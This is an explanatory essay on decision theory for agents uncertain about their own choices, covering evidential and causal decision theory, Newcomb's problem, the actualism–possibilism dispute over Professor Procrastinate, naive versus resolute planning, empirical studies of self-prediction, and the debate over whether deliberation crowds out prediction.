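# Decision theory for agents that are uncertain about their own choices and dispositions

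## What an agent can fail to know about itself

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that acts on something like beliefs and desires, whether a person or a computer program. Most textbook examples concern uncertainty about the outside world, such as whether it will rain or what another player will do, but agents can also be uncertain about themselves. A person who resolves to work on her book every morning may already doubt that she will still be doing so in a month, and she may not know how much she wants to finish it. Similarly, a program that predicts its surroundings may be uncertain about its own behaviour when that behaviour is part of what it must predict. Philosophers, and researchers who build mathematical models of agents, disagree about whether an agent can have probabilities for its own choices, whether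 it should use them, and what goes wrong if it does.

Much of that disagreement takes two formulas for granted, so they come first.

### Options and expected utility

An option is an act that the agent can choose now. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, contrasts a person falling out of a helicopter with a hiker reaching a junction. The person falling will hit the ground whatever she thinks or wants. Only the hiker has options, because which way she turns depends on the decision that her beliefs and desires lead her to make.

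How the agent describes an option also matters. In another of Schwarz's examples, someone finds a shrub whose berries are blueberries, but for all she knows they are poisonous tutsan berries. Her option is to eat a berry from the shrub. If she described this option as "eat a blueberry", her calculation would leave out the risk of poisoning by relying on a fact she does not know.

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a small choice with numbers. A student wonders whether to study for an exam. Her options are to study or not, and the states of the world that matter are that she passes or that she fails. An option and a state together make an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how much she wants it:

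| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies (no fun) | 1 | −8 |
| She does not study (fun) | 5 | −2 |

She also has credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Her credence that she will pass is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities if she takes that option. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

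Studying changes her chance of passing. If that chance were fixed, she should have fun, because she would do better that way whether she was going to pass (5 against 1) or fail (−2 against −8). Everyone in the debate agrees that it is a mistake to argue for having fun by treating the chance as fixed. They disagree about how to avoid the mistake, that is, about how to read the "if" in "its probability if she takes that option".

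### The evidential and the causal formula

On one reading, the "if" expresses ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes that she has done the act and looks at how likely each outcome is on that supposition. This gives evidential decision theory (EDT), which ranks an option A by

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, U(O) is the utility of an outcome, and P(O | A) is the agent's credence in the outcome given the act. That conditional credence is a ratio: her credence that she does A and O comes about, divided by her credence that she does A. The calculation for the student used this formula.

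Causal decision theory (CDT) starts from the thought that an act can be a sign of something good without doing anything to bring it about. It has several versions. David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), built his from what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the things that the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She spreads her credence over these hypotheses, works out how good the act would be under each, and takes the average:

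EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A),

where the sum runs over the causal hypotheses K. The probability in this formula is her credence in K as it stands, with no "given A" attached.

Three hypotheses are enough for the student, with credences chosen to fit the figures above:

| Causal hypothesis | Credence | Utility if she studies | Utility if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| She passes either way | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
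| She passes only if she studies | 0.7 | 1 | −2 |
| She fails either way | 0.1 | −8 | −2 |

Multiplying and adding gives 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, as before. In her case, studying is evidence of passing only because it helps cause passing, and the two formulas give the same values whenever that is true.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which they differ, and Nozick (1969) published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Suppose that the predictor correctly forecasts 99% of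 one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, that the agent knows all this, and that her utilities are dollar amounts.

For EDT the act counts as evidence about the forecast:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An agent who follows EDT takes one box. With these sums of money, it would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

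Under CDT, there are two causal hypotheses. Either the million is in the box whatever she does, or the box is empty whatever she does. We write p for her credence in the first.

- one-boxing: p × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 for every value of p, so an agent who follows CDT takes both.

Philosophers have argued about the case for more than fifty years without settling it. One-boxers point out that people who take one box almost always leave with a million, people who take both almost always leave with a thousand, and money was the only aim. Two-boxers answer that people who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but flying business class would not make anyone rich, a comparison Schwarz also gives in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Likewise, they say, one-boxers leave with more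 because they were offered a better pair of boxes. Two-boxers also argue that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box would advise taking both whether it was full or empty, so the agent knows the advice before hearing it.

Less artificial cases can have the same structure. Suppose two prisoners, held apart, must each decide whether to confess. Each gets 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 8 years. One prisoner thinks her partner, who reasons much as she does, is 80% likely to make the same choice as her. EDT's formula favors silence, because her expected sentence is 2.4 years if she stays silent and 4 years if she confesses. CDT's formula favors confession, because confessing shortens her sentence whatever her partner does.

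### Four objects of uncertainty

In both cases, an agent's belief about itself is also a belief about the world. For example, an agent that expects to take both boxes also expects an empty box. Discussions of such beliefs can go wrong by failing to distinguish between several things that an agent may be uncertain about.

- The option it is weighing now. In an example from Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, someone choosing between red and white wine with dinner may, before she has made up her mind, have some probability that she will end up with the red.
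- Its later choices. Someone about to open a box of chocolates may not know whether she will stop at one, as Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, observes.
- Its own credences, utilities and available acts. Nobody can reliably feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358, to take a case from Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* (2024).
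- The output of its own decision procedure, regarded as a computation. A program may have its complete source code in memory and not yet have worked out what that code will return.

These kinds of uncertainty overlap, and one often produces another. The diner may be unsure what she will order because she is unsure how much she likes the red. But an agent can also have one kind without another. The diner may have no clear idea of her utilities and still be quite sure that she will order the red, since she always does.

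Uncertainty about a computation differs from uncertainty about the present option in what would remove it. A friend who has watched the diner order for years could give her evidence that she lacks. The program already has all the evidence it needs but must still do the computation, just as someone who knows how to multiply must still work out 4,871 × 3,996. Researchers call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from facts that one already has.

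A disposition is what an agent would choose in a given situation, whether or not the situation ever arises. An agent that is uncertain about a later choice is often uncertain both about whether the situation will arise and about what it would choose if it did.

An agent's disposition to act a certain way in a situation can have effects even if that situation never arises. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) discusses a case in which an honest and accurate predictor knows whether a house has termites. The predictor sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000 only if one of two things is true: the house has no termites and the owner would pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and the owner would not pay. Suppose the house has no termites and the owner would refuse to pay. She never has the chance to refuse, because her disposition to do so is the reason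 no letter came.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem also responds to a disposition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Paul Weirich notes that a causal decision theorist may therefore think it rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, and still think that one-boxing is the wrong act once the boxes are on the table.

### Why the formulas do not require self-knowledge

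Neither formula takes into account how well the agent knows itself. Each takes the agent's credences, utilities and options and returns a ranking of the options. The agent's actual credences and utilities determine which option has the highest expected utility whether or not it can say what they are, just as a person's height and weight determine her body-mass index whether or not she has ever stood on a scale. Isaacs and Levinstein add that if decision theory had nothing to offer people who are unsure of their credences, utilities or options, it would have nothing to offer on any decision an ordinary person has ever made.

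An agent who cannot tell what her credences are may also be unable to tell which option the formula ranks highest, so she cannot follow it reliably. She may even have to bet on what her own credences are. Mistakes about options cause a different problem. Schwarz imagines an agent who believes that her options are A and B when they are really A and C, and both B and C would be better than A. Recommending C seems wrong, since she has no idea that she can do it, and recommending B seems pointless, since she cannot.

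The probability of the option under consideration is also missing from both formulas. In EDT it cancels out. If the student thinks it 50% likely that she will study, her credence that she studies and passes is 0.45, and 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. If she thinks it only 10% likely, the sum is 0.09 / 0.1, which is 0.9 again. In CDT the probability of the act can come in indirectly, through the credences in the causal hypotheses. Let q be the Newcomb agent's credence that she will take one box. Then her credence that the million is there is

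p = 0.99 × q + 0.01 × (1 − q) = 0.01 + 0.98 × q.

By CDT's formula, the two options are worth 892,000 and 893,000 to her at q = 0.9, and 108,000 and 109,000 at q = 0.1. Her opinion about what she will do greatly changes both values, but the gap between them stays at 1,000. Soares and Levinstein discuss another problem with a predictor in which the gap changes too, so that whichever act the agent becomes confident of performing looks worse than the alternative. Before we can say what she should do in that case, we have to settle whether someone who is still deliberating can have a credence like q at all, which some philosophers deny.

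Later choices seem to fit the formulas more easily. The person with the chocolates can treat "I will stop at one" as a state of the world, give it a credence, and work out whether to open the box. But she might also object that stopping is up to her, and that she should decide to stop instead of estimating the chance that she will. The formulas do not settle which attitude she should take, because they apply only once she has specified her options and what she is uncertain about.

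A program with access to its own code is the hardest case for the formulas. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that the usual models of rational choice put the agent outside the world it reasons about and leave it uncertain only about empirical facts, not about the results of calculations. Such an agent does not need to predict itself. An agent that is part of the world it models may come to know what it will do, and its credence in every other option is then zero. EDT's formula divides by that credence, so the expected utility of those options is undefined (0/0). Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider making the agent artificially unsure of its own action to avoid dividing by zero, but find this remedy unsatisfactory. CDT's formula does not divide by the probability of the act, but it still requires an account of what would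 have happened if a deterministic program had returned a different output.

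## Later choices: whether to predict them or to settle them by a plan

### Not knowing and not having decided

Someone who is uncertain whether she will read a book that a friend gave her usually just hasn't made up her mind. Hansson calls this agentive uncertainty, in contrast to epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the book is a translation. The same question can be epistemic for one person and agentive for another. For example, before a teacher settles a student's grade, the student doesn't know what it will be, while the teacher hasn't decided yet.

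If a person fully controls her later acts, she can treat a series of decisions as one by choosing the best plan and then following it. If she has no control over them, she should predict them as she would predict other people's acts, or prepare for the worst.

Hansson's gymgoer does not know which position she is in. She has decided to go to the gym twice a week, and wonders whether to buy a 12-month card or pay for each visit. The card saves money only if she keeps to her plan. She has read a consumer adviser's warning that most beginners overestimate how often they will go, along with the advice to wait until they have a habit before buying a card. But she also thinks buying the card might be a way to make herself go. Hansson finds both lines of thought reasonable.

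In each of two other cases of his, one approach looks clearly better. In the first, a secret agent decides that she will never give anything away under torture, so she volunteers for a mission with a high risk of capture, although she knows more secrets than the other candidates. She would have done better to ask how people actually behave under torture. In the second, a woman who is determined to be faithful to her partner knows that she is easily seduced when drunk. Alone in a bar with a man who keeps offering her drinks, she tells herself that she cannot control herself and that there is no point in trying. This forecast may be accurate, but she uses it as an excuse, and she wakes up full of remorse.

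People often cannot find out which kind of uncertainty they have, so they cannot simply choose the method that suits it. Compromising between the two methods is also difficult, because if the gymgoer gives herself a 60% chance of keeping to her plan, she is already treating her choice as something to predict.

### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have argued about the same problem using a case in which we know what the agent will later choose. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the case famous in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen credit the original version to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978 as Holly Goldman.

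In their telling, a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper that the student will soon give as a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from somebody else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and then writes nothing, the student will get no offer. She is able to write the review, but if she agrees, she will freely choose not to.

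Suppose the outcomes have these values:

| What she does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines | 5 |
| Accepts and does not write it | 0 |

Let q be her credence that she will write the review if she accepts. If she treats this as something to predict, accepting has an expected value of 10 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 10q, while declining is worth 5 for certain, so she should accept only if q is greater than one half. If she has written two of the last five reviews she agreed to and bases q on that record, q is 0.4, accepting has an expected value of 4, and she should decline.

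The threshold depends on how bad it would be to accept and fail. If that outcome were worth −100 instead of 0, accepting would make sense only if q were above 105/110, or about 95%.

If she instead treats her later choice as hers to settle, she chooses among three plans, and the calculation doesn't involve q. The best plan is worth 10 and begins with saying yes.

### What she would do and what she could do

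In the philosophers' version of the case, q is 0, meaning that she will not write if she accepts. Actualists conclude that she ought to decline, because they judge an act by what would actually happen if she did it, including what she would do later. Possibilists conclude that she ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action she can take. The two camps can agree on all the facts about what she could and would do, but they disagree about whether her own future failing should count as one of the circumstances she has to work with.

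The student's interests are a reason to favor actualism. If the professor accepts, as possibilism requires, the student gets no offer instead of the second-rate one that declining would have secured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a variant in which the student would commit suicide after getting no offers. Possibilism still implies that the professor ought to accept, however terrible the result. A friend who knew the professor's habits would surely advise her to decline.

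Possibilists reply that an obligation can be conditional. The professor unconditionally ought to accept and write, but given that she is not going to write, she ought to decline. As for the friend, Fred Feldman points out that giving advice is itself an act, and that the best advice to give may be false. If an ornery child always does the opposite of what we tell him, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should not tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. This is a fair answer, but it narrows the dispute. Once both camps agree that a professor who will not write had better decline, they mostly disagree about whether she does something wrong in declining.

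Possibilists think she does. On their view, actualism lets people escape obligations by having bad characters. Only the professor's own unwillingness keeps the student from getting the first-rate offer, and actualists treat that unwillingness as her reason for saying no. For a more violent example, suppose a murderer will freely choose to kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today.

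Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, answer this by separating the question of how to evaluate options from the question of which options to compare (quoted in the blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute*, 2009). If the professor compares accepting with declining, accepting is worth 0 and declining is worth 5, so she ought to decline. If she compares whole courses of action, accepting and writing is worth 10, declining 5, and accepting without writing 0, so she ought to accept and write. Both conclusions are true, so she has not escaped the obligation to write. Similarly, the murderer ought to kill nobody over the two days.

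Jackson and Pargetter argue, in another passage, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that she can act in a way that leaves no obligation unfulfilled, even though she now seems to have two that she cannot fulfil together. She ought to decline because she would not write if she accepted. If she did accept and write, that reason would no longer hold, and she would have no obligation to decline.

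Jackson and Pargetter must reject a principle that most people find obvious, that if you ought to do A and B, then you ought to do A. They hold that the professor ought to accept and write, but deny that she ought to accept. Critics also complain that their view leaves open which "ought" she should act on when she has to answer the email. Other actualists, including Goldman in her early work, avoid the conflict by evaluating only the next step and then whatever step would follow it. The professor then has a single instruction, to decline, but these actualists cannot give Jackson and Pargetter's answer about the murderer.

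Possibilism can be lenient too. Timmerman and Philip Swenson imagine Apathetic Andy, who can spend tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues that people should give much more to charity. Andy could donate his spare income tomorrow in either case, but he will do so only if he reads Singer. Since playing games and then donating is one of the best things he could do, possibilism permits him to play games tonight, even though he will then spend the money on more games.

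The same problem arises outside morality, when only the agent's own interests are at stake. Christopher Woodard describes Smith, who would benefit from buying a plane ticket and taking the flight, but is afraid of flying and would not board. Woodard finds it hard to believe that Smith's not boarding is irrelevant to whether Smith should buy the ticket, and asks why moral choices should be any different. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, replies that they are no different, and that Smith should buy the ticket and board the plane because Smith can do so. Many people will find this harder to accept when only Smith's money is at stake. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers' intuitions about prudential cases are at least mixed.

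### What an intention formed now can secure

A position between the two comes close to Hansson's question about control. Suppose two professors would each agree to write a review and then not write it. The first would fully intend to write it when she agreed, but would put it off when the time came, whatever she intended today. The second would already be planning to break her word, but if she decided now to agree and to write the review, she would do both.

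On Goldman's later view, and on the views now called securitism, an agent should take a later act as given only if no decision she can make now would change it. So the professor who would not keep her word even if she now intended to should decline. The professor who would keep it if she sincerely decided to should accept, and her plan to break it does not excuse her. The simpler forms of actualism imply that both should decline.

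Critics object that securitism still excuses people whose vices are strong enough to defeat any intention they could form today. Securitism also requires the agent to know what her intentions can achieve, but the gymgoer is unsure whether a firm decision in January will still get her to the gym in June.

Most of this debate also assumes that there is a definite fact about what the agent would freely do. A later paper, *Probabilism*, offers a solution for people who think freedom requires an open future, in which there may be no such fact.

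### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists came to the same problem by studying people whose preferences change as a date gets closer. Robert Strotz, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), asked what such a person should do about a plan she will later want to abandon. She may fail to notice the problem and make the plan anyway. She may bind herself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Or she may choose the best plan among those she will actually follow.

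Economists now call an agent naive if she expects to keep to whatever plan looks best today, and sophisticated if she correctly predicts her later choices and picks the best option given them. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin compared the two in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). In one of their examples, a woman goes to the cinema every Saturday, and the films over the next four weeks are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. She has to write a report on one of those Saturdays and miss that week's film. She is also present-biased, which here means that she always counts future costs and pleasures at half their value.

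In advance, she would want to write the report on the first Saturday, when she would lose only 3. If she is naive, on the first Saturday she compares a loss of 3 today with a loss of 5 next week, which feels like 2.5. She puts the report off, sure that she will write it next week. Next week she compares 5 with half of 8 and puts it off again. On the third Saturday she compares 8 with half of 13, puts it off once more, and misses the best film.

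If she is sophisticated, she reasons backwards. She knows that on the third Saturday she would put the report off until the fourth. On the second Saturday, then, she would be choosing between a cost of 5 now and a cost of 13 later, which feels like 6.5, so she will write it then. Knowing this on the first Saturday, she waits a week, because a cost of 5 later feels like 2.5, which is less than the cost of 3 now. Because she predicts her own choices correctly, she bears a cost of 5 instead of 13.

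Foreseeing her later choices does not always help. Suppose instead that she has no report to write and has a ticket for just one of the four films. In advance, she would want to save it for the last film. If she is naive, she waits for two weeks and then uses the ticket on the third Saturday, because 8 now is better than half of 13. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would use it on the third Saturday, so on the second the choice is between 5 now and half of 8, and she would use it then. On the first Saturday the choice is therefore between 3 now and half of 5, so she uses the ticket at once, on the worst film.

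| | Writes the report on | Uses the ticket on |
|---|---|---|
| Plan made in advance | Saturday 1 (cost 3) | Saturday 4 (value 13) |
| Naive | Saturday 4 (cost 13) | Saturday 3 (value 8) |
| Sophisticated | Saturday 2 (cost 5) | Saturday 1 (value 3) |

With the ticket, an accurate prediction of her own weakness gives her a reason to be weak sooner.

Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), argued that a rational agent can do better than this by being resolute. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and later carries it out because she adopted it, even where she would have chosen otherwise without the plan. A resolute woman who planned the week before would get the results in the top row of the table. A resolute professor accepts, writes, and gets 10, while a sophisticated professor who would not write if she accepted declines and gets 5. A way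 of forcing herself to write would be worth up to 5 to the sophisticated professor, but a resolute professor would not need one.

Critics ask why the agent should stick to the plan on the third Saturday. By then she prefers to see the film, and it seems odd to say that rationality requires her to act against that preference because of a decision she no longer agrees with. McClennen's defenders can answer that someone who reconsiders every plan whenever her preferences change will predictably do worse, by her own standards, than someone who doesn't, and that the agent can see this on the third Saturday as well as she could before.

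Even if resoluteness is rational, an agent may not have it. When the student's email arrives, a naive professor and a resolute one both say yes and expect to write the review. They may also feel equally determined. Their behavior differs only when the time comes to write, so an agent who wonders whether to rely on her own resoluteness must still predict what she will do.

### Resolving against the evidence

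Berislav Marušić thinks it is a mistake to put the question this way. His *Evidence and Agency* (2015) is about people who promise or resolve to do something despite evidence that they may well fail, such as a smoker who resolves to quit while knowing that most attempts do not last. She seems to face a dilemma, because believing that she will quit goes against the evidence, but without that belief it is hard to see how her resolution can be sincere. She could resolve only to try, but that is a weaker resolution, just as promising at a wedding to try to stay married is weaker than the usual promise.

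Marušić answers that the smoker may believe she will quit. He argues that when an action is up to us, we can settle whether we will do it by considering whether we have good enough reasons to do it, and we can base the belief that we will do it on those reasons instead of on a forecast. If the smoker only asked how likely someone like her was to succeed, she would be taking an observer's view of something that is hers to decide, as the woman in the bar did.

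If this sounds like a license for wishful thinking, Marušić can reply that wishful thinking is about things that are not up to us. A person cannot make it sunny tomorrow by having good reasons to want it, but she can stop smoking because she has good reasons to stop. She can still use the evidence to judge how difficult quitting will be and what precautions to take.

The reply is more convincing as a defence of the gymgoer's belief than as a reason to take risks based on it. If she may believe that she will go twice a week, it seems that she should buy the card, and even bet a friend that she will use it, but few people would advise a beginner to do that. The professor's case is harder, because the student suffers if the professor's resolution fails. Marušić's view also applies only as far as the action really is up to the agent. An addict, or a secret agent facing torture, may be wrong about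 that, which brings back the uncertainty that Hansson described.

### How well people predict themselves

How much this dispute matters in practice depends partly on how often people fail to do what they planned. Gyms are a useful case to study because their members pay in advance for visits they intend to make.

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) uses the contracts and daily attendance records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members could pay by the month, pay for a year, or buy passes at about $10 a visit. The paper focuses on 866 people who chose the monthly contract without an employer subsidy. In their first six months, these members paid an average of about $75 a month for 4.36 visits, or $17.27 a visit. Eighty percent of them would have saved money by paying per visit. Among those who joined early enough to have several years of records,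 the average member spent $1,423 over the whole membership and would have saved $614 of it by paying per visit.

This alone does not show that the members predicted badly, because a sophisticated member might buy a monthly contract on purpose. Visits cost nothing extra once she has paid, which could help get her to the gym. The gymgoer makes the same argument for the card. But on average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of her contract, at a cost of $187. Someone who foresaw her own behavior would not pay for months of commitment that no longer got her to the gym. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the simplest explanation, though they add that pressure from sales staff could account for most of what they found.

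Their direct evidence about predictions is more limited. They interviewed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall and asked those who used a health club how often they expected to go in the next month. The average answer was 9.5 visits, compared with an actual average of 4.17 in the club records. At 9.5 visits a month, a monthly contract would have made sense. But the survey and the records covered different people, and nobody checked how often those surveyed actually went.

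Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym* describes a later experiment on 836 new members of a single gym. On average, they predicted that they would go three times a week. Researchers divided them into groups and offered some a gift card worth $30 or $60 for going nine times in six weeks. Members went about twice in the first week, and after eight weeks they were going about once a week. The gift cards made no significant difference.

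These people had joined a gym, and many had presumably resolved to use it. If resolutions were usually enough, the gap should have been smaller. The figures give a gymgoer who is deciding whether to buy a card good reason to take the consumer adviser's warning seriously. However, a member who tells a researcher that she will go three times a week may be announcing a plan instead of making a forecast. If so, the gap shows that she did not carry out her plan, but it is less clear that she misjudged the evidence.

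An experiment on generosity gets around part of this problem by also asking people about others, whose behavior they can only predict. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) examined whether people who think themselves kinder than their peers are wrong about themselves or about their peers. In one of their studies, described in Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001), students said they would give about half of their $5 fee to charity if they had the chance, and that other students would give about $1.80. When students had the chance, they gave $1.53 on average, which was close to the forecast for others but well below the forecast for themselves.

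In another study, students could take on a long, unpleasant task or leave it to someone else, sometimes a ten-year-old girl, and do an easier one. Many predicted that they would do the unpleasant task themselves, especially to spare the girl. Most of those who faced the real choice took the easier task, and it made no difference whether the other person was a child.

The donation study was small, with about 13 donors, judging by the release's figures of $19.89 in total and $1.53 each. Epley has since qualified the broader idea as well. His experiments with Nadav Klein, reported in Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?*, suggest that people do not necessarily think they are holier than others, only less evil.

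If the pattern holds, it suggests that ordinary people can know enough about themselves to make sophisticated choice practical. The students had the information they needed, and would have predicted their own behavior much more accurately if they had applied to themselves the forecast they made for everyone else.

The same result shows that we can conclude little from a person's sincere statement that she will do the decent thing, at least when she has made no particular effort to resolve to do it. It does little to settle the argument between actualists and possibilists. Every student could have given the whole $5, as nothing prevented it, and possibilists never claimed that people do the best they can. The result does not refute Marušić either, because he accepts that the evidence is against us in many of the cases he cares about.

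People can predict their own behavior to some extent, though their errors vary. *Predictions on the go*, a paper on how people forecast their spending, cites research in which people underestimated a week's spending by about 30%, and another study in which 35% of forecasters missed their savings goal for the summer. Presumably most of the others reached it. The paper also notes that an optimistic prediction can help bring about the predicted behavior.

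This point complicates any advice to be realistic. Suppose the professor's record gives her a 0.4 chance of writing the review, but she would have a 0.6 chance if she were confident of writing it. If she goes by her record, accepting is worth 4 and she should decline, but if she can become confident, accepting is worth 6 and she should accept. The chance she needs for her calculation therefore depends on what she comes to believe about herself.

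Hansson points out that doctors deal with this all the time. A good doctor tells a smoker that he can quit if he really tries, because hearing this makes success more likely. If he tries and fails, she talks about his circumstances and how to change them rather than blaming him, because blame would make the next attempt less likely to succeed. Treating oneself the same way would be useful, but Hansson doubts that many people can. It is often easy to give someone else a belief that goes beyond the evidence, but much harder to give oneself such a belief on purpose. He suggests that people's well-known tendency to overestimate their own control may sometimes have the same effect.

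## Why some hold that a deliberating agent cannot predict its own choice

The gymgoer and Professor Procrastinate wondered what they would do weeks later. Some philosophers accept such predictions but deny that an agent can predict the choice it is making now. On their view, until a diner decides between red and white wine, she has no credence, whether 0.5 or any other number, that she will order the red.

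### What the thesis forbids and what it allows

An option-credence is an agent's credence that it will take a particular option among those it is now choosing between. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two claims about option-credences. The weak thesis is that an agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1 while choosing among them. The strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. The philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan "Deliberation crowds out prediction" usually refers to the strong thesis.

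In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) states both claims more carefully. The diner can be certain that she will order one of the two wines, as long as she has no credence about which. In his version of the weak thesis, she must regard each option as a serious possibility. He treats the strong thesis as a norm. An agent could assign numbers to its options without contradicting itself, but it should not have credences in them that also serve as its betting rates.

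The thesis is compatible with most predictions. The waiter can have a credence about what the diner will order, and the diner can have one about what her partner will order. On Monday she can have a credence about what she will drink on Friday, provided she isn't already deciding that. She can also have credences conditional on her options, such as how likely she is to enjoy the meal if she orders the red wine.

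But the ban also rules out an overall credence in anything else whose probability depends on what the agent chooses. The student who wondered whether to study had a credence of 0.9 that she would pass if she studied and 0.2 if she did not. If she also had an overall credence of 0.55 that she would pass, her credence that she would study would have to be 0.5, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. So if she can't have a credence that she will study, she can't have an overall credence that she will pass either.

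Not every defender exempts later acts. Frederic Schick, who defends the weak thesis, thinks it covers options that an agent expects to face in the future, because she can already agonize about them. Rabinowicz describes a game in which an agent who could not predict her later choice would do worse. The first player can end the game with 9 for each player, or pass. If she passes, the second player can end it with 0 for each, or pass back to her, and she then chooses between 0 and 10 for each. Both players do best if they both pass and she then takes the 10. But it makes sense for her to pass at the start only if she can count on herself to take the 10 at the end.

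### From Ramsey to Liu and Price

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, find the idea in Frank Ramsey, the philosopher who worked out in the 1920s how to measure degrees of belief by choices among gambles. Ramsey wrote in 1929 that a person deliberating about an act is not trying to discover whether she will do it, because she can make it true or false that she will. He allowed that she can ask about a later act, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by dissociating herself from her future self.

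Wolfgang Spohn made the idea a claim about decision theory in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977). He thought probably anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things under one's own control. He gave two arguments, one about betting and one about usefulness. From 1989 on, Levi added a third, that if agents had credences about their own options, the rules of rational choice would rule nothing out. In 2016 Hájek argued against all arguments of this kind, naming Itzhak Gilboa, Huw Price and Jennie Louise among the thesis's other defenders. Liu and Price (2019) replied to him in *Heart of DARCness* with an argument based on how people know their own minds.

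Levi uses the thesis to reject Richard Jeffrey's formulation of evidential decision theory, which gives a probability to every proposition, including those about the agent's own acts. He also denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. On his reading, the agent learns how likely each choice is given each forecast. To work out how likely each forecast is given her choice, she also needs a probability for the forecast itself, but that would fix a probability for her choice, which the thesis rules out.

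Rabinowicz expects this view to require smaller changes to decision theory and game theory. EDT's formula uses only conditional credences, and an agent might have those without having credences in the acts they are conditional on. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who knows directly what share of one-boxers and of two-boxers the predictor gets right has all the formula requires. Game theorists often assume common knowledge among the players that all of them are rational, which implies that each player knows she will choose rationally herself. Rabinowicz thinks that for most purposes they could assume instead that each player believes the others are rational, though he is less sure that every result would still hold.

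### Bets on one's own choice

Spohn's betting argument starts from the usual way of measuring a credence. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.4 will pay up to $4 for a bet that returns $10 if it rains, and up to $40 for one that returns $100. Her credence is the ratio of the highest price she will pay to the payout, and this ratio stays the same whatever the size of the bet.

Suppose an agent can do A, which is worth 5 to her, or B, which is worth 3, and someone offers her a bet that she will do B. Without the bet, she would do A. If she buys the bet, she can win it by doing B, and B is then worth 3 plus the stake minus the price. This is more than 5 whenever the stake exceeds the price by more than 2.

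| Stake of the bet on B | She buys at any price below | Price divided by stake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 98 | 0.98 |

The ratio rises from a third to almost 1, though only the size of the bet has changed. She would also pay 10 for a stake of 15, which brings a gain of 5, but not 2 for a stake of 3, which has the same ratio but brings a gain of only 1. If a credence is a steady betting rate, she has no credence that she will do B.

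Rabinowicz objects that this argument assumes she is certain she will do B once she has bet on it. If she thought she might do A, she would have to worry about losing her money. She could be certain only if she were sure of her own rationality. But an agent who is sure of that and knows which act is best is already certain what she will do, which conflicts with even the weak thesis.

He then repairs Spohn's argument. The agent needs only to think she would probably do B after betting on it. The offer of the bet then makes B more probable than it was before, so her response can't measure the credence she had without the offer.

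This version of the argument may rule out too much. A bet on what she will do next Friday would also give her a reason to do it, yet most defenders of the thesis accept that she can predict what she will do then. They could reply that she might forget the Friday bet as soon as she had made it, so that it gave her no motive when the day came, whereas she has no time to forget a bet on a choice she is making now.

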